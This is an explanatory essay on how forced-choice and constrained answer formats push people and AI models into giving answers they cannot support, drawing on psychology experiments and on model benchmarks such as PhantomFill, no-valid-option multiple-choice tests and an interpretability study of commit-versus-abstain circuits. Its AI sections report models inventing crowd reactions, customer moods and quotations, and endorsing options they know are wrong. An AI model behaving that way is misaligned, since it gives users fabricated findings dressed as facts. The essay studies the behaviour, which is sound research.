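People's assumptions about the questioner seem to be part of the explanation. In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (2004), Waterman, Blades and Spencer staged an event for 149 children, who were later interviewed by someone who had been either present or absent. Children were more likely to admit that they didn't know an answer if the interviewer had been absent. A child may reasonably suppose that an adult who saw the event wouldn't ask an unanswerable question. Looking back on this research in *The Psychologist*, Waterman noted that children and adults can understand the same question-and-answer exchange differently.

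In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), children's answers to unanswerable questions became less accurate when the questions were repeated. The 136 children, aged five, seven and nine, watched a 15-minute presentation and answered 20 questions about it a week later, each three times in the same interview. They changed their answers to unanswerable questions more often than their answers to answerable ones. This gives some support to the courtroom objection to repeated questions ("asked and answered"), at least for children.

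### Does a third option help?

Many American interviewers of children try to avoid forcing a choice by adding "or something else" to the end of a question. London and her co-authors tested this wording with 94 children aged three to five. A research assistant touched each child on harmless places such as the elbow, and a week later an interviewer asked 30 questions. Half the children chose between two answers, as in "Did you play with a doll or a monkey?", and the other half heard the same questions with "or something else" added. A child who chose "something else" then had to say what it was.

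| Type of question | Correct with two options | Correct with "something else" added |
|---|---|---|
| One option is right | 61% | 54% |
| Neither option is right | 15% | 31% |
| The child can't know the answer | 23% | 30% |

Only the middle row shows a statistically reliable difference, and even there the children were wrong or unsure more than two-thirds of the time. On questions the children could not know the answer to, they chose one of the two offered answers 74% of the time without the extra option and 48% with it. But many who avoided the two offered answers then made up their own, so the extra option delayed many errors instead of preventing them. For example, one child who was asked whether an unnamed doll was called Sally, Sammy or something else answered "Uncle Frank".

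"Something else" is also the wrong option for a child who doesn't know, because it implies that they have a different answer, which the follow-up question then asks for. The children may not have understood the option, since they chose it 35% of the time, about as often as if they had picked one of three answers at random. London and colleagues also cite a study by Stolzenberg, McWilliams and Lyon in which children did almost equally well with and without the option.

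### Freedom to withhold an answer

Adults can make much better use of a chance to decline. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first Roman emperor was. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and state how likely each answer was to be right. In the second round they took the same test but could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel in the moderate-penalty group and ten in the high-penalty group.

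Two scores are needed to see what changed. If a person faces $N$ questions, answers $V$ of them and gets $C$ right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{V}, \qquad \text{quantity} = \frac{C}{N}$$

Suppose five people were at a meeting and a witness correctly names three of them. The witness's accuracy is 100% and quantity score is 60%. If the witness also names somebody who wasn't there, accuracy drops to 75% and the quantity score stays the same. When a person must answer every question, the number of answers given ($V$) equals the number of questions ($N$), so the two scores are identical and the test can't show which answers the person would have left out.

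| Test | Every question forced | Free to skip, moderate penalty | Free to skip, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 46.7% correct | 76.4% accuracy, 38.0% quantity | 88.1% accuracy, 38.5% quantity |
| Five options | 63.5% correct | 84.4% accuracy, 47.3% quantity | 91.1% accuracy, 43.6% quantity |

Accuracy rose in the second round because the students left out answers they doubted, not because they knew more. They changed only about 1% of their answers. Some of the omitted answers were right, so the amount of correct information fell. The table understates how much the high penalty reduced quantity because the students in that group happened to do better in the first round. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith put quantity at 39.1% under the high penalty and 44.6% under the moderate one.

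The students seem to have followed a simple rule, which was to answer if their confidence exceeded some threshold. The ideal threshold depends on the penalty. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $k$ and the probability of being right is $p$, then answering is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average, while skipping is worth nothing. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and about 91% with a penalty of 10. The students' estimated thresholds averaged 61% and 84%, respectively, and a threshold rule correctly described 92% of their decisions about whether to answer.

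A forced format removes the threshold, so respondents have to report their best guess even if it is probably wrong. Someone reading the answers can't tell these guesses from answers the respondents were sure of. On a yes-or-no question, a person who thinks "yes" is 51% likely gives the same answer as a person who is certain of it.

In three earlier experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith had also separated the effect of choosing from a list from the effect of having to answer. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses generally trust a free account more than answers to directed questions. But a witness giving a free account can both supply the words and leave things out, while a typical multiple-choice test allows neither. The experiments tested all four combinations of these conditions. When people could skip questions, they were about equally accurate whether they wrote their own answers or picked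 from a list, so the advantage of the free account came from the freedom to leave things out.

This suggests that a fixed list of values harms accuracy less than having to choose one of them. That holds only if the list contains a correct answer, as theirs always did. If it doesn't, as in the questions about Sally and Sammy, the list itself is also a problem.

### When people don't know that they don't know

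The freedom to decline helps only people who can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For instance, many people confidently name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia.

When the students could skip questions instead of having to answer them all, their accuracy rose from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the deceptive ones. They were just as selective with the deceptive questions, but their confidence on those was a poor guide to whether they were right. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so they would have lost money on the deceptive questions alone.

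The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore put together a set of non-deceptive questions that were about equally hard, with 11.2% correct when the students had to answer. Accuracy on that set rose to 63.0% when students could skip questions, so difficulty was not the main cause.

People can also avoid mistakes by answering less precisely, which Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call control over "grain size". A witness who isn't sure that something happened at 6:20 can say "early in the evening" and be both honest and useful. A yes-or-no format rules out this and every other qualification, even when it includes an escape option. Someone asked "Did it happen before half past six?" may have to guess or say "I don't know", when the most informative honest answer is "probably".

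### Opinions about a law that does not exist

Pollsters face the same problem with opinions. *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact* (Greenberg and Harris, 2022) gives three real examples of surveys that can lead to false conclusions. Even a carefully worded question can produce an opinion where none existed before. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published an experiment in which interviewers asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. No such law existed, but about a third gave an opinion on it.

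Many of the people who gave an opinion were probably trying to be helpful. The question implies that the law exists, just as "the broken headlight" implies that a headlight was broken. A person can guess from the law's name what it might do and answer from a general view of government. The other two-thirds said they had no opinion, even though no one had offered them that option. They could not have done so if the question had strictly required "agree" or "disagree".

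Bishop and colleagues also tested a "don't know" filter, a question or phrase that allows people to have no opinion. An interviewer might begin with "Do you have an opinion on this, or not?" and ask about the fictitious act only if the answer is yes. Far fewer people then gave an opinion on the act. A weaker version adds "or don't you have an opinion?" to the question.

Filters, like the freedom to skip questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's tests, can lose true answers, because someone with a weak but real opinion may say "no opinion" to save time. Whether this matters depends on the survey's purpose. A campaign that wants to know which way undecided people lean may prefer to push them to answer, while a newspaper reporting what the public thinks of a law should not count people who have never heard of it.

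Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is a different problem that a filter doesn't solve. Pollsters can detect it by giving a statement to half of a sample and its opposite to the other half. Suppose 60% of one half agree that individuals are more to blame than society for crime, and 55% of the other half agree that society is more to blame. These add up to 115%, so if the halves are alike, at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

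Some people agree out of politeness or deference to the interviewer, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections. A common remedy is to ask people to choose between the two statements, so that neither choice counts as agreeing. This removes the bias towards "agree" but still forces a choice. A filter lets people abstain but does little to reduce the bias, so fixing both problems requires both changes to the question.

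### Invented answers that people later remember

A forced answer can also affect what a person says later. Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza developed the standard experiment on this in 1998. They showed children and college students a nine-minute film clip, then asked them questions about it, including some about things that clearly hadn't happened in the clip. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain. In a later memory test, people in the first group sometimes said they had seen the details they had made up. Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect.

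People can also falsely report whole events after being made to describe them. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed people a video in which a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance and fell. The interviewer told some of them that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe the prank. After a week, those who had been warned that the interview contained misleading questions mostly did not report the prank. After eight weeks, many described it as part of the video, including people who had rejected it earlier.

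A later meta-analysis makes the effect look less certain. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 results from 12 studies. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00), which would usually count as medium-sized. But the studies varied so much that the expected range for a new study ran from −0.84 to 2.05, which includes both very large effects and effects in the opposite direction.

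Much of the evidence comes from within-person comparisons, which test whether people later accept details they had to invent more often than false details that are new to them. The average effect in these studies was 1.12. In studies that compared people who had to answer with a separate control group, it was only 0.32, and the confidence interval included zero. A separate control group is the better test of compulsion, because a within-person comparison also includes the effect of hearing the question. The question "What kind of prank was it?" is misinformation even if nobody insists on an answer. Riesthuis and colleagues accept that this misinformation may account for the effect.

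They also found that people remembered invented answers as true more often when they had given them voluntarily than when they had been forced to. This comparison is biased because it leaves out everyone who said "I don't know" when given the choice. Those who still answered were probably the people who found their inventions most believable. Four studies that Riesthuis and colleagues reviewed separately suggest that the interviewer's reaction also matters. When the interviewer replied "That's right" to an invented answer, people were more likely to remember it as true and were more confident about it.

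### Cross-examination

Cross-examination combines leading questions, closed questions and repetition, so an experiment on it measures their combined effect. The review *Disorder in the courtroom* quotes questions that lawyers asked children, including "It would have been pretty dark, was it?" and some that suggest the child was mistaken or lying.

Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne found in 2003 that cross-examination made children aged five and six less accurate about an event they had experienced. Nine- and ten-year-olds also became less accurate under the same procedure. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras reported in 2011 that cross-examination reduced the accuracy of adult witnesses too. In a further experiment, children of five and six visited a police station and gave their accounts within a few days. Their accuracy fell under cross-examination whether they were questioned one to three days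 later or eight months later. If fading memory were the main reason, accuracy should have fallen more after the longer delay, so the pressure of the questions is the more likely cause.

Lawyers defend cross-examination as a way to expose lies, and there is some evidence that it does. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* compared children coached to report a misdeed they hadn't witnessed, children coached to deny one they had, and children who weren't coached. Cross-examination was better than a second round of ordinary questions at getting the truth from coached children who had lied, but it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations. The questioning seems to have moved children away from their first answers, whether those were true or false.

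### Predictions for AI models

Koriat and Goldsmith's results are the safest to apply to models, because their students answered from general knowledge, as models often do, and because the benefit of skipping questions is partly arithmetic. If the skipped answers would have been wrong more often than the rest, the remaining answers must be more accurate on average. An escape option should therefore help a model to the extent that the model abstains more often when it would be wrong, though it will probably also lose some correct answers.

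Adding an escape option to Usman's experiment should prevent most of GPT-5.5's inventions, because the model detected that the replies were missing when it could answer in free prose. The option should do little for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented a reaction even in free prose. Similarly, a "don't know" option does little for a student who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The studies by Waterman, Blades and Spencer suggest that closed questions do little harm when the answer is clear and much more when there isn't one. Models should therefore give false assent mostly to unanswerable and loaded questions. This prediction is less secure because the children's guesses depended partly on what they thought the interviewer knew. Models might have learned a similar assumption from human writing, in which people who ask for a yes or no usually believe that one of them is right.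 A tester could check this by stating in the prompt that the user doesn't know whether the question has an answer. If models behave like the children, they should then abstain more often.

Loftus and Palmer's suggestion that wording alters memory doesn't apply to a model. Their other, simpler explanation, that an uncertain person leans towards whatever the wording suggests, could apply because it doesn't involve memory. If so, suggestive wording should affect a model most when it has little evidence of its own, like the students who couldn't judge speed.

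Forced confabulation is even less likely to carry over to AI models in its human form, because it seems to depend on people forgetting, over days or weeks, whether they saw something or made it up. A model that starts a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier answer to confuse with the facts. Within one conversation, the model may build on its earlier answer, but this would be a different mechanism with a similar result, and the effect should appear at once instead of growing over eight weeks. Researchers could test for this by asking the same free-form question with and without the forced answer earlier in the conversation.

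The experiments on repetition and cross-examination depend most on social pressure. A child questioned by a persistent adult may be tired, frightened or eager to please, and a model has no comparable stake in ending the interview. A model may still change its answer if its training has rewarded agreement with users, so the human results are a reason to test repeated questions on models but a poor guide to the size of any effect. The results on acquiescence are even less useful as a guide, because politeness and the wish to save effort push people towards "yes", while a model trained to be cautious could as easily lean towards "no".

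## Answer formats with no place for "I cannot tell"

In the experiments on children and adults, yes-or-no questions did the most harm when they had no answer. Constrained decoding is the clearest example of how this can happen in AI models, because its effect on an answer can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a blocked answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether most replies to a post were supportive, and the model has seen none of them. For the first token of its answer, the model puts 90% of the probability on words that begin an abstention, 6% on "yes" and 4% on "no". If the format allows only "yes" and "no", the software sets the 90% to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.10, so that they add up to 100%, which gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%.

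*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* gives the general formula. If $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for a token $v$, and $V$ is the set of tokens that the format allows next, the new probability is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z} \ \text{ if } v \in V, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad \text{where } Z = \sum_{u \in V} p(u)$$

$Z$ is the share of probability that the model gave to the allowed answers before the blocking, which is 0.10 in the example. "Yes" is one and a half times as likely as "no" both before and after the blocking, but the new probabilities don't show the value of $Z$. A model that gave 54% to "yes", 36% to "no" and 10% to abstaining would also end up at 60% and 40%. A program that receives the "yes" can't distinguish the two models. If the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing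 at random, both models answer "yes" every time.

Blocking can't raise the probability of any answer by more than $1 - Z$. When a model would have said "yes" or "no" anyway, $Z$ is close to 1 and blocking changes almost nothing. The danger is confined to questions where the model would mostly have written something else.

Khatun and Brown found values of $Z$ near zero in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024). They gave 26 open-weight models statements to judge, with the options "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", lettered A to D. One common way to score such tests is to record whichever letter has the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. For 17 of the models, the four letters together had a probability of about zero, so the recorded answer was just the largest of four negligible numbers.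 Fifteen of those models got the same letter for almost every statement. A low $Z$ doesn't always mean that a model would have abstained, since some of these would have started with "The answer is". These were also small models from 2023, and half of them chose "A" almost every time even when they could write freely.

The formula also shows how an escape option can fail. Suppose the developer adds "unknown" as a third allowed value, but the model was going to write "I haven't seen the replies" and had put only 2% on the word "unknown". After blocking, "yes" has 50%, "no" has 33% and "unknown" has 17%. "Unknown" gets no extra share for meaning the same as the blocked sentence, because the software doesn't compare meanings. Mentioning "unknown" in the prompt should help, because the model can then abstain with that word.

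Blocking preserves the ratio between "yes" and "no", but other parts of a format can change it. In *Schema-Key Wording*, one field was renamed from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, while the structure of the form stayed the same. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%.

Enforcing a format does fix errors of form. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that five small models produced valid forms 79% to 93% of the time without enforcement and 100% of the time with it. Enforcement repaired missing fields, among other errors. But a model may omit a field because it has nothing to put there, and forcing it to fill the field then removes the only sign of that.

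### Formats that a model is only asked to follow

An instruction to answer "yes or no only" doesn't block other answers, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly, although the user sees the same "yes" either way. The instruction is part of the model's input, so it changes the probabilities the model computes, perhaps to 59% for "yes", 39% for "no" and 2% for everything else.

How much an instruction shifts the probabilities depends on training, and developers train models hard to follow formats. On OpenAI's test of complicated forms, a 2023 version of GPT-4 complied less than 40% of the time, compared with 93% for a later OpenAI model trained for the purpose. Usman suggests that companies train format compliance as a strict requirement and admissions of ignorance as a mild preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. This is plausible, but Usman tested finished models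 and could not observe their training.

Some prompts go further and tell the model what to enter when it can't find the answer. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, does this for required fields. In a text field, the model should normally write "#". In a field with a closed list of values, it should use the form's default if there is one and otherwise the first value on the list. If the list is "positive, negative, mixed" and the form has no default, the model should record missing information as "positive". Someone reading the data can recognise "#" as a blank but could mistake "positive" for a finding.

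### Thirteen models and a missing conversation

*PhantomFill*, from July 2026, compares answer formats while keeping the question and the evidence the same. Usman gave models 40 posts on subjects such as health, parenting and city policy, all missing the text of their replies, and asked them to describe the public reaction. Each model answered in prose, in a form that accepted an escape option in every field, and in a form with no escape option that required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. Any concrete answer was necessarily invented, so a program could score the forms without judging their content. As a control, Usman also supplied posts with three replies that agreed with one another, to detect models that abstain regardless of the evidence.

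| Share of trials with an invented reaction | Prose | Form with escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

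Most of these figures come from 40 trials, so GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 13% in prose and as low as 91% with required fields, which would still leave a gap of 78 percentage points. GPT-5.5 used the escape option every time it was available. The option made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented a reaction in nearly every prose answer too.

Gemma 4 26B used the escape option in 40% of trials and invented reactions less often with it than in prose, so Usman slightly overstates the result in writing that all nine open-weight models ignored the option. For most of the others, the format can't be the main cause, because they invented reactions nearly every time in prose as well. Gemma 4 e4B is an exception, since it was honest in about a third of its prose answers but in only 8% of its forms, even though each form let it abstain.

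Usman then used constrained decoding to enforce the form on five open-weight models, while still allowing "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In about 200 trials, the models never abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they abstained 12 times on the level of controversy. In a typical form, the model called the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a comment that nobody had made and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape option where using it would mean giving up an answer. But these five models also invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of prose trials, so a simpler explanation is that they probably had a low chance of abstaining in any format.

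The enforced test did not include GPT-5.5 or any Claude model, so it does not cover the case in the arithmetic example, where a model would almost certainly abstain if the software allowed it.

#### Closed lists and text fields

Usman repeated the comparison with 20 customer-support tickets whose main text said only that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape option, but it invented something in all 20 forms with required fields. In all 20, it gave an unsupported answer for the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a closed list. It invented entries in the list of complaints in 3. In the text field for a customer quotation, it always wrote "no quote available" or something similar.

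GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from a customer who had been in touch three times before. That may be a fair guess. In prose or a text field, the model could have written "probably frustrated". A closed list doesn't allow this, so a guess looks the same as something the customer said.

Number fields have the same weakness. An example form in OpenAI's developer guide lets a model leave the unit of a temperature empty but requires the temperature itself to be a number between −130 and 130. A model with no weather data would have to make up a temperature.

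#### Instructions that the form defeats

Developers often try to prevent inventions by forbidding them in the prompt. Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, this cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model, but Phi-4 went from always inventing sentiment to always returning empty values. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided inventing sentiment with or without the instruction.

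Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, and a model that invented an answer in all ten could still answer honestly up to 26% of the time. The instruction may therefore have helped a little. Still, a developer who tests such a warning with prose answers and then switches to a form could lose most of its benefit without noticing.

#### Refusing the form

The three Claude models responded differently to the required fields. Haiku 4.5 refused every form but had invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers, so the form made its answers more honest rather than producing false assent. Sonnet 4.6 filled in most forms with invented answers, and Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53 forms.

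Usman concludes that resistance comes from training rather than model size, because the smallest and largest of the three models refused and the middle one didn't. Three models from different releases can't establish that. Usman also ran the three models through Anthropic's coding tool and GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's. Such tools may add hidden instructions that affect how readily a model fills in a form.

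The subject mattered too. On the support tickets, all three Claude models refused to invent anything, including Sonnet, which had readily described an imaginary crowd. Making up one customer's words may more closely resemble the lies that training discourages than summing up a crowd does. The ticket form also asked for a word-for-word quotation, which made it hard to overlook that the evidence was missing. When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

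When a model refuses by writing a paragraph, a program that expects a form will usually report an error, much as if the model had crashed. On the tickets, Opus partly solved this by returning a small form of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A program could read that form, but only if its developer had planned for it. In the main experiment, only GPT-5.5 with an escape option never invented anything or returned a broken form.

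#### Inventions and false assent

Filling a field with an invention is close to false assent, but false assent needs a claim that the model can affirm, such as "most of the replies supported the post". On Usman's form, the model had to state the sentiment itself. The experiment therefore shows that a format can turn an abstention into an assertion, but not whether models lean towards "yes" when somebody else supplies the claim. A yes-or-no version of the question, which Usman did not try, would test that directly.

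#### Function calls

Models face a similar choice when they call functions. To book a flight, a model fills in a form with the date and destination and sends it to another program. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) pairs tasks that a model can complete with versions that lack something it needs. In those versions the model should hold back, and it is allowed to reply in ordinary text instead. When the user had left out a value, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 made the right decision about whether to act 81.8% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did so 82.2% of the time. When the function itself was missing, their scores were 79.7% and 74.6%. Allowing a model to reply in text therefore doesn't ensure that it decides correctly. The errors include holding back when the model should have acted, so they don't measure how often models make up what is missing.

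### Questions with no correct option

If every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong, a model can't answer honestly by picking one. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "What is 0+0?", offered only 1 and 4 as options, and told them to respond solely with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. One version of the prompt included a warning that the correct answer might be missing, another gave no hint, and a third included an instruction to choose even if both options were wrong.

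| Share of sums on which the model rejected both options | Warned | No hint | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% |
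| DeepSeekMath-7B, after instruction training | 30% | 12% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after preference training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All of these models scored at least 86% when one of the two options was right, so they could do the sums. GPT-4o almost never objected in any version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always objected after a warning and almost never without one, so it could object, but the plain instruction wasn't enough to make it do so.

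A base model has learned only to continue text, and companies then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Qwen2-Math got much worse at rejecting bad options after that training, which fits Usman's idea that training models to comply makes them less likely to abstain. But the comparison makes base models look better than they are, because one that ignores "respond solely with A or B" and writes "0" gets full marks even if it did so only because it never learned to follow instructions. The decline also isn't inevitable, since preference training more than reversed the decline that instruction training had caused in DeepSeekMath.

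Rejection rates depend heavily on the exact prompt, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama 3.1-405B rejected 42.5% of the questions under the original wording and an average of 80.2% across six similar wordings. When Góral and colleagues removed the instruction to answer only A or B, models rejected bad options more often. This comparison is close to the paired test, and it suggests that the restriction is a cause of false assent. They also offered random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" as the answers to sums. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked a noun every time, while Llama 3.1-405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math refused every time. Góral and colleagues also found that pressure to pick from a closed list can weaken refusals on safety grounds.

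People make the same mistake, but less often. Fifty volunteers answered 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions with no correct option. On average, they got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and spotted 2.02 of the trick ones, and 14 people spotted none. Góral and colleagues write that over 80% struggled with the trick questions, which doesn't fit these figures. If 14 people spotted none and the average was 2.02, at least 29 of the 50 must have spotted all three.

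#### Tests on newer models

Kim and Jung (2026) ran a fairer test on more recent models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, removed the correct option and told the models to write "ABSTAIN" if no remaining option was valid. The models could reason before answering, and the prompt stated a penalty for wrong choices. The models still picked a wrong option between 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) and 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano) of the time. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

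A model might choose a wrong option because it can't solve the problem. To check this, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all of several runs with the right option present. When that option was removed, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time. These cases come close to false assent, since the model had repeatedly picked the right answer and then endorsed a different one. A few may result from flaws in the test, because a remaining option can be equivalent to the right answer, though Kim and Jung tried to filter out such cases.

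Models seem to pick wrong options more often outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably answered before, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also deleted correct answers and tested eleven models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on all six of the paper's benchmarks, but its rate ranged from 17% on questions about long reading passages to 54% on medical questions with images. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions.

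#### Why models pick a wrong option

One possible reason is that a model treats multiple choice as a comparison. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that a model picks whichever option fits best, without judging whether it is true. An answer of "B" would then mean only that B fits better than the alternatives. As in the arithmetic of blocking, comparing the options leaves out how good any of them is.

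Confidence scores may not reveal that a question has no correct choice. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from the lists it gave models. The models' average confidence in the choices they made was still 0.49 to 0.71 on one set of questions and 0.74 to 0.87 on two others. A developer who accepted any answer with confidence above 0.7 would have accepted many of these wrong answers.

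Adding "none of the above" lets a model answer honestly when no other choice fits. In the same study, models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists of random, unrelated choices, but for only 7% to 37% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The option thus works much better when the other choices are absurd than when they are plausible, which is when people most need it.

Smaller models use the option badly in other ways. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), on one set of questions Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time when that was the correct answer, and usually picked a famous name instead. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025), some models worked out the correct number, didn't find it among the options, and kept recalculating until they reached one that was listed. This happened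 in about 29% of a Gemma model's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of a Llama model's, even though the models could have chosen "Something else".

### How a model commits to an answer

A model that invents an answer may still contain information indicating that the question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this information inside ten open-weight models. They mixed answerable questions with questions that had no known answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which they had removed. They let the models reply freely.

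Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's scores for the first token of its reply. They put the tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", into a set $\mathcal{A}$ and all others, including "Yes" and "No", into a set $\mathcal{C}$. Writing $z_t$ for the score of token $t$, they define the margin

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

A positive margin means the model's best way to start an answer outscores its best way to start an abstention. The margin is a difference in scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the earlier example, if the full 90% for abstaining were on one token, the margin would be $\ln(0.06/0.90)$, or about −2.7, and the model would normally abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

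Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models answered most of the unanswerable questions that had a positive margin.

A model computes its scores in a series of layers, and each part of each layer adds something to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each part raised or lowered the margin. In a typical model, about 5% of the parts accounted for most of the effect. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers. The total moved towards answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even for questions on which the model finally abstained. The parts that favoured abstaining moved it back only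 after that, and on many unanswerable questions their effect was too weak to make the model abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the account by changing the strength of these parts. Moderately strengthening the ones that favour abstaining cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even making them a thousand times stronger didn't eliminate false answers. Removing the parts that favour answering made models answer more often, which doesn't fit easily with a simple picture of two opposing forces. Apparently those parts also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

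Decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often when a small program read the contributions of these parts separately than when they were based on the margin alone. The program also reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained more information about whether a question had an answer than their replies showed.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test any format restriction, so applying their findings to forms is an inference. An enforced yes-or-no format removes every token in $\mathcal{A}$, so the late correction can't produce an abstention, however strong it is. An instruction to answer yes or no leaves those tokens available, so it can only work by changing the margin. Researchers could compute the margin for the same unanswerable question with and without "yes or no only", and see whether the instruction strengthens the early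 push towards answering or weakens the late correction.

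## One-word answers and the loss of reasoning

Many questions have a correct "yes" or "no", but a model may need to work it out. To tell whether 9,677 is prime, a person would try dividing it by small numbers first, and a model that can write freely can do the same. If the user demands one word, the model can't write out those steps before answering, so its answer is less likely to be right. It also can't add a qualification, such as "I have only checked the factors up to 50", so a doubtful answer looks like a certain one.

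### Answering with and without written steps

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must find it with only that token's computation. If the model writes its reasoning first, each step becomes part of the text it continues from, so later tokens can build on it.

Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for an answer and $r$ for a piece of reasoning. A model that answers at once gives $a$ the probability $p_{\text{direct}}(a \mid q)$. If it reasons first, the probability of $a$ is an average over everything it might write on the way:

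$$p_{\text{reasoned}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answering immediately says "yes, 9,677 is prime" 30% of the time. When it reasons first, 80% of its attempts are sound and lead to "yes" 95% of the time. The other 20% contain an error and lead to "yes" 10% of the time. The probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. If 80% of its attempts contained an error instead, the probability would be 27%, slightly worse than answering immediately.

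The direct and averaged probabilities would be equal if a model answering at once took account of all the reasoning it might have written. Nothing in how the model works guarantees this, because it has not carried out that reasoning.

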